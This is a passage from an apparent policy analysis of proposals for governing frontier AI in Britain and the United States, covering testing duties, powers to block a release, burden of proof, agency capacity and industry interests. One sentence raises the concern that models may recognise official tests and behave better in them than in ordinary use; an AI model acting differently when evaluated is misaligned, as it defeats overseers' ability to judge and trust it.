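A committee of British MPs similarly concluded that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The country has no legal definition of acceptable risk for frontier AI, no legal right of access to models, no duty on developers to provide safety evidence before release, and no power to halt deployment. AISI tests many models, but it is not a regulator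 and relies on companies' cooperation. The committee points out that this cooperation does not guarantee any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

In a BBC interview in early December, the UK Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law requiring independent tests, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). He warned that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone.

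Reynolds has a point, because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and the committee acknowledges that they are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. Britain can set conditions for selling a product there, as it does with its self-driving test for cars, but a company could respond by not offering its model in Britain. An attacker elsewhere could still use the model against British targets, and anyone could still download an open one. The argument is weaker against some of the committee's other ideas. For example, a duty to report serious incidents would place little burden on a company and would not delay a release. The committee also wants an international convention in 2027, when Britain holds the G20 presidency. A convention would reduce the disadvantage of acting alone.

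### What it would take to block a model

A test has limited value if nobody can act on the result. Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

This puts the burden of proof on the government, the reverse of the rule Anthropic applied to itself in 2025. Suppose federal testers think there is a 30 per cent chance that a model could help a small group kill thousands of people, and that an attack would take a year to prepare. Anthropic's 2025 policy would have required it to add safeguards, but under the bill government lawyers would struggle to stop the model's release, because the probability is below 50 per cent and a judge might not call a danger "imminent" if it is a year away.

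There are good reasons to demand strong evidence before blocking a product. A mistaken order could cost a company billions of dollars, and an official might use the power to punish a company for its politics. But measures short of a ban need not all meet the same standard. Microsoft suggests a sequence that begins with requests for information and more testing, then moves to safeguards and conditions on deployment, and ends where necessary with restricted access to computing power or stronger public control. Under this approach, a 30 per cent risk could be enough to require a safeguard even if it were too low for a ban.

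In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal regime for models capable enough to pose catastrophic risks, with revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers. A government agency would have authority to act on test results. In a November essay, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed letting the government block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public is "unacceptable". He called for a well-defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

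Whether an agency can block a release before a court rules may matter more than the wording. Courts in the United States and Britain can usually review an agency's decision even if a law provides no special appeal. If the agency can block first and the company has to sue, a dangerous model stays unreleased during the case, and the company bears the cost of delay. If the government has to win in court first, millions of people may be using the model before a judge rules. A short automatic hold, perhaps 30 days, with a hearing before it ends, would divide the burden more evenly between the company and the public.

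| Proposal | What would start the duty | Who would decide | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage reviews | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | OpenAI | Company practice |
| Waiting period | A model with significantly greater capabilities | A federal agency could lengthen the wait | Proposed at 60 to 90 days; Anthropic waits 14 days voluntarily |
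| Federal hazard levels | A model's place on an official scale | Several agencies write the scale and federal examiners check safeguards | Proposed |
| Californian baseline standards | To be settled | The state | Recommended |
| Mandatory government testing | The planned release of a frontier-defining model | Government | Proposed by Microsoft |
| British powers over access, evidence and deployment | Several triggers, including release and serious incidents | Government, accountable to Parliament | Recommended by MPs; the Business Secretary rejects mandatory testing |
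| Court order against a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Draft bill |

### Whether governments could do the work

Most of these proposals assume that officials can judge a frontier model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questioned this assumption in a June critique of OpenAI's plan for federal regulation. It argued that the plan gave much more detail on the parts that could take effect quickly, especially overriding state laws, than on the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that the rest depended on. Most of what the system needed to work did not yet exist, it said, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

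Microsoft replies that governments can use the standards and methods that companies and independent testers already have, while keeping control of the requirements and the important decisions. Governments may also need fewer people than it seems. METR's study of one threshold at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks. At that rate, covering four dangers at five companies twice a year would take 1,120 person-weeks, or roughly 24 full-time staff, which is a small office by government standards. But each of them would need skills for which AI companies pay extremely well, and METR had the advantage of being invited to do its study.

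Models may also recognise an official test as a test and behave better in it than they would in ordinary use.

Rule-making is slow compared with AI progress, even on the hazard-level proposal's schedule. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would grow about 2.4-fold during the six months that agencies spent writing their levels. The levels would then need regular revision. China's framework has had an edition every year since 2024, so a government body can update guidance that often, though binding rules usually take longer. Legislators can reduce the problem by putting the duty and the agency's powers in the statute and leaving the levels to the agency. Triggers based on events, such as "before release", also need less revision because they will mean much the same in 2030, whatever models can do by then.

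### Who gains from the rules

Several of the plans come from companies that the rules would cover. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a September response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares.

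Rules can favour large companies by imposing fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 4 per cent for one earning $500 million. Exempting small companies reduces this disadvantage, but it also exempts any small company with a dangerous model.

The waiting period could help or hurt the leading company, depending on what officials compare a new model with. If they compare it with the best model in the industry, only the leader has to wait, and its rivals can catch up in the meantime. That may encourage the leader to hold back or hide what it has. If they compare it with the company's own previous model, a company far behind has to wait whenever it makes a large improvement, even though the leader already uses something better. That protects Anthropic's position. A government that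 wanted to slow the most dangerous work would probably choose the industry-wide comparison and rely on inspectors to catch concealment.

Anthropic's proposals include some protection against companies choosing lenient evaluators. Under its June framework, each developer would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The October draft bill was weaker because evaluators would not have needed a licence. In his November outline, Amodei returned to testing by the government or by organisations it licenses.

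Two other parts of the November outline go against Anthropic's narrow interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they complied with every rule. Mowshowitz, often a critic of the company, strongly agreed with both. Continued liability would matter particularly if the official tiers were badly drawn, because a company could not defend itself just by showing that its model stayed below the threshold.
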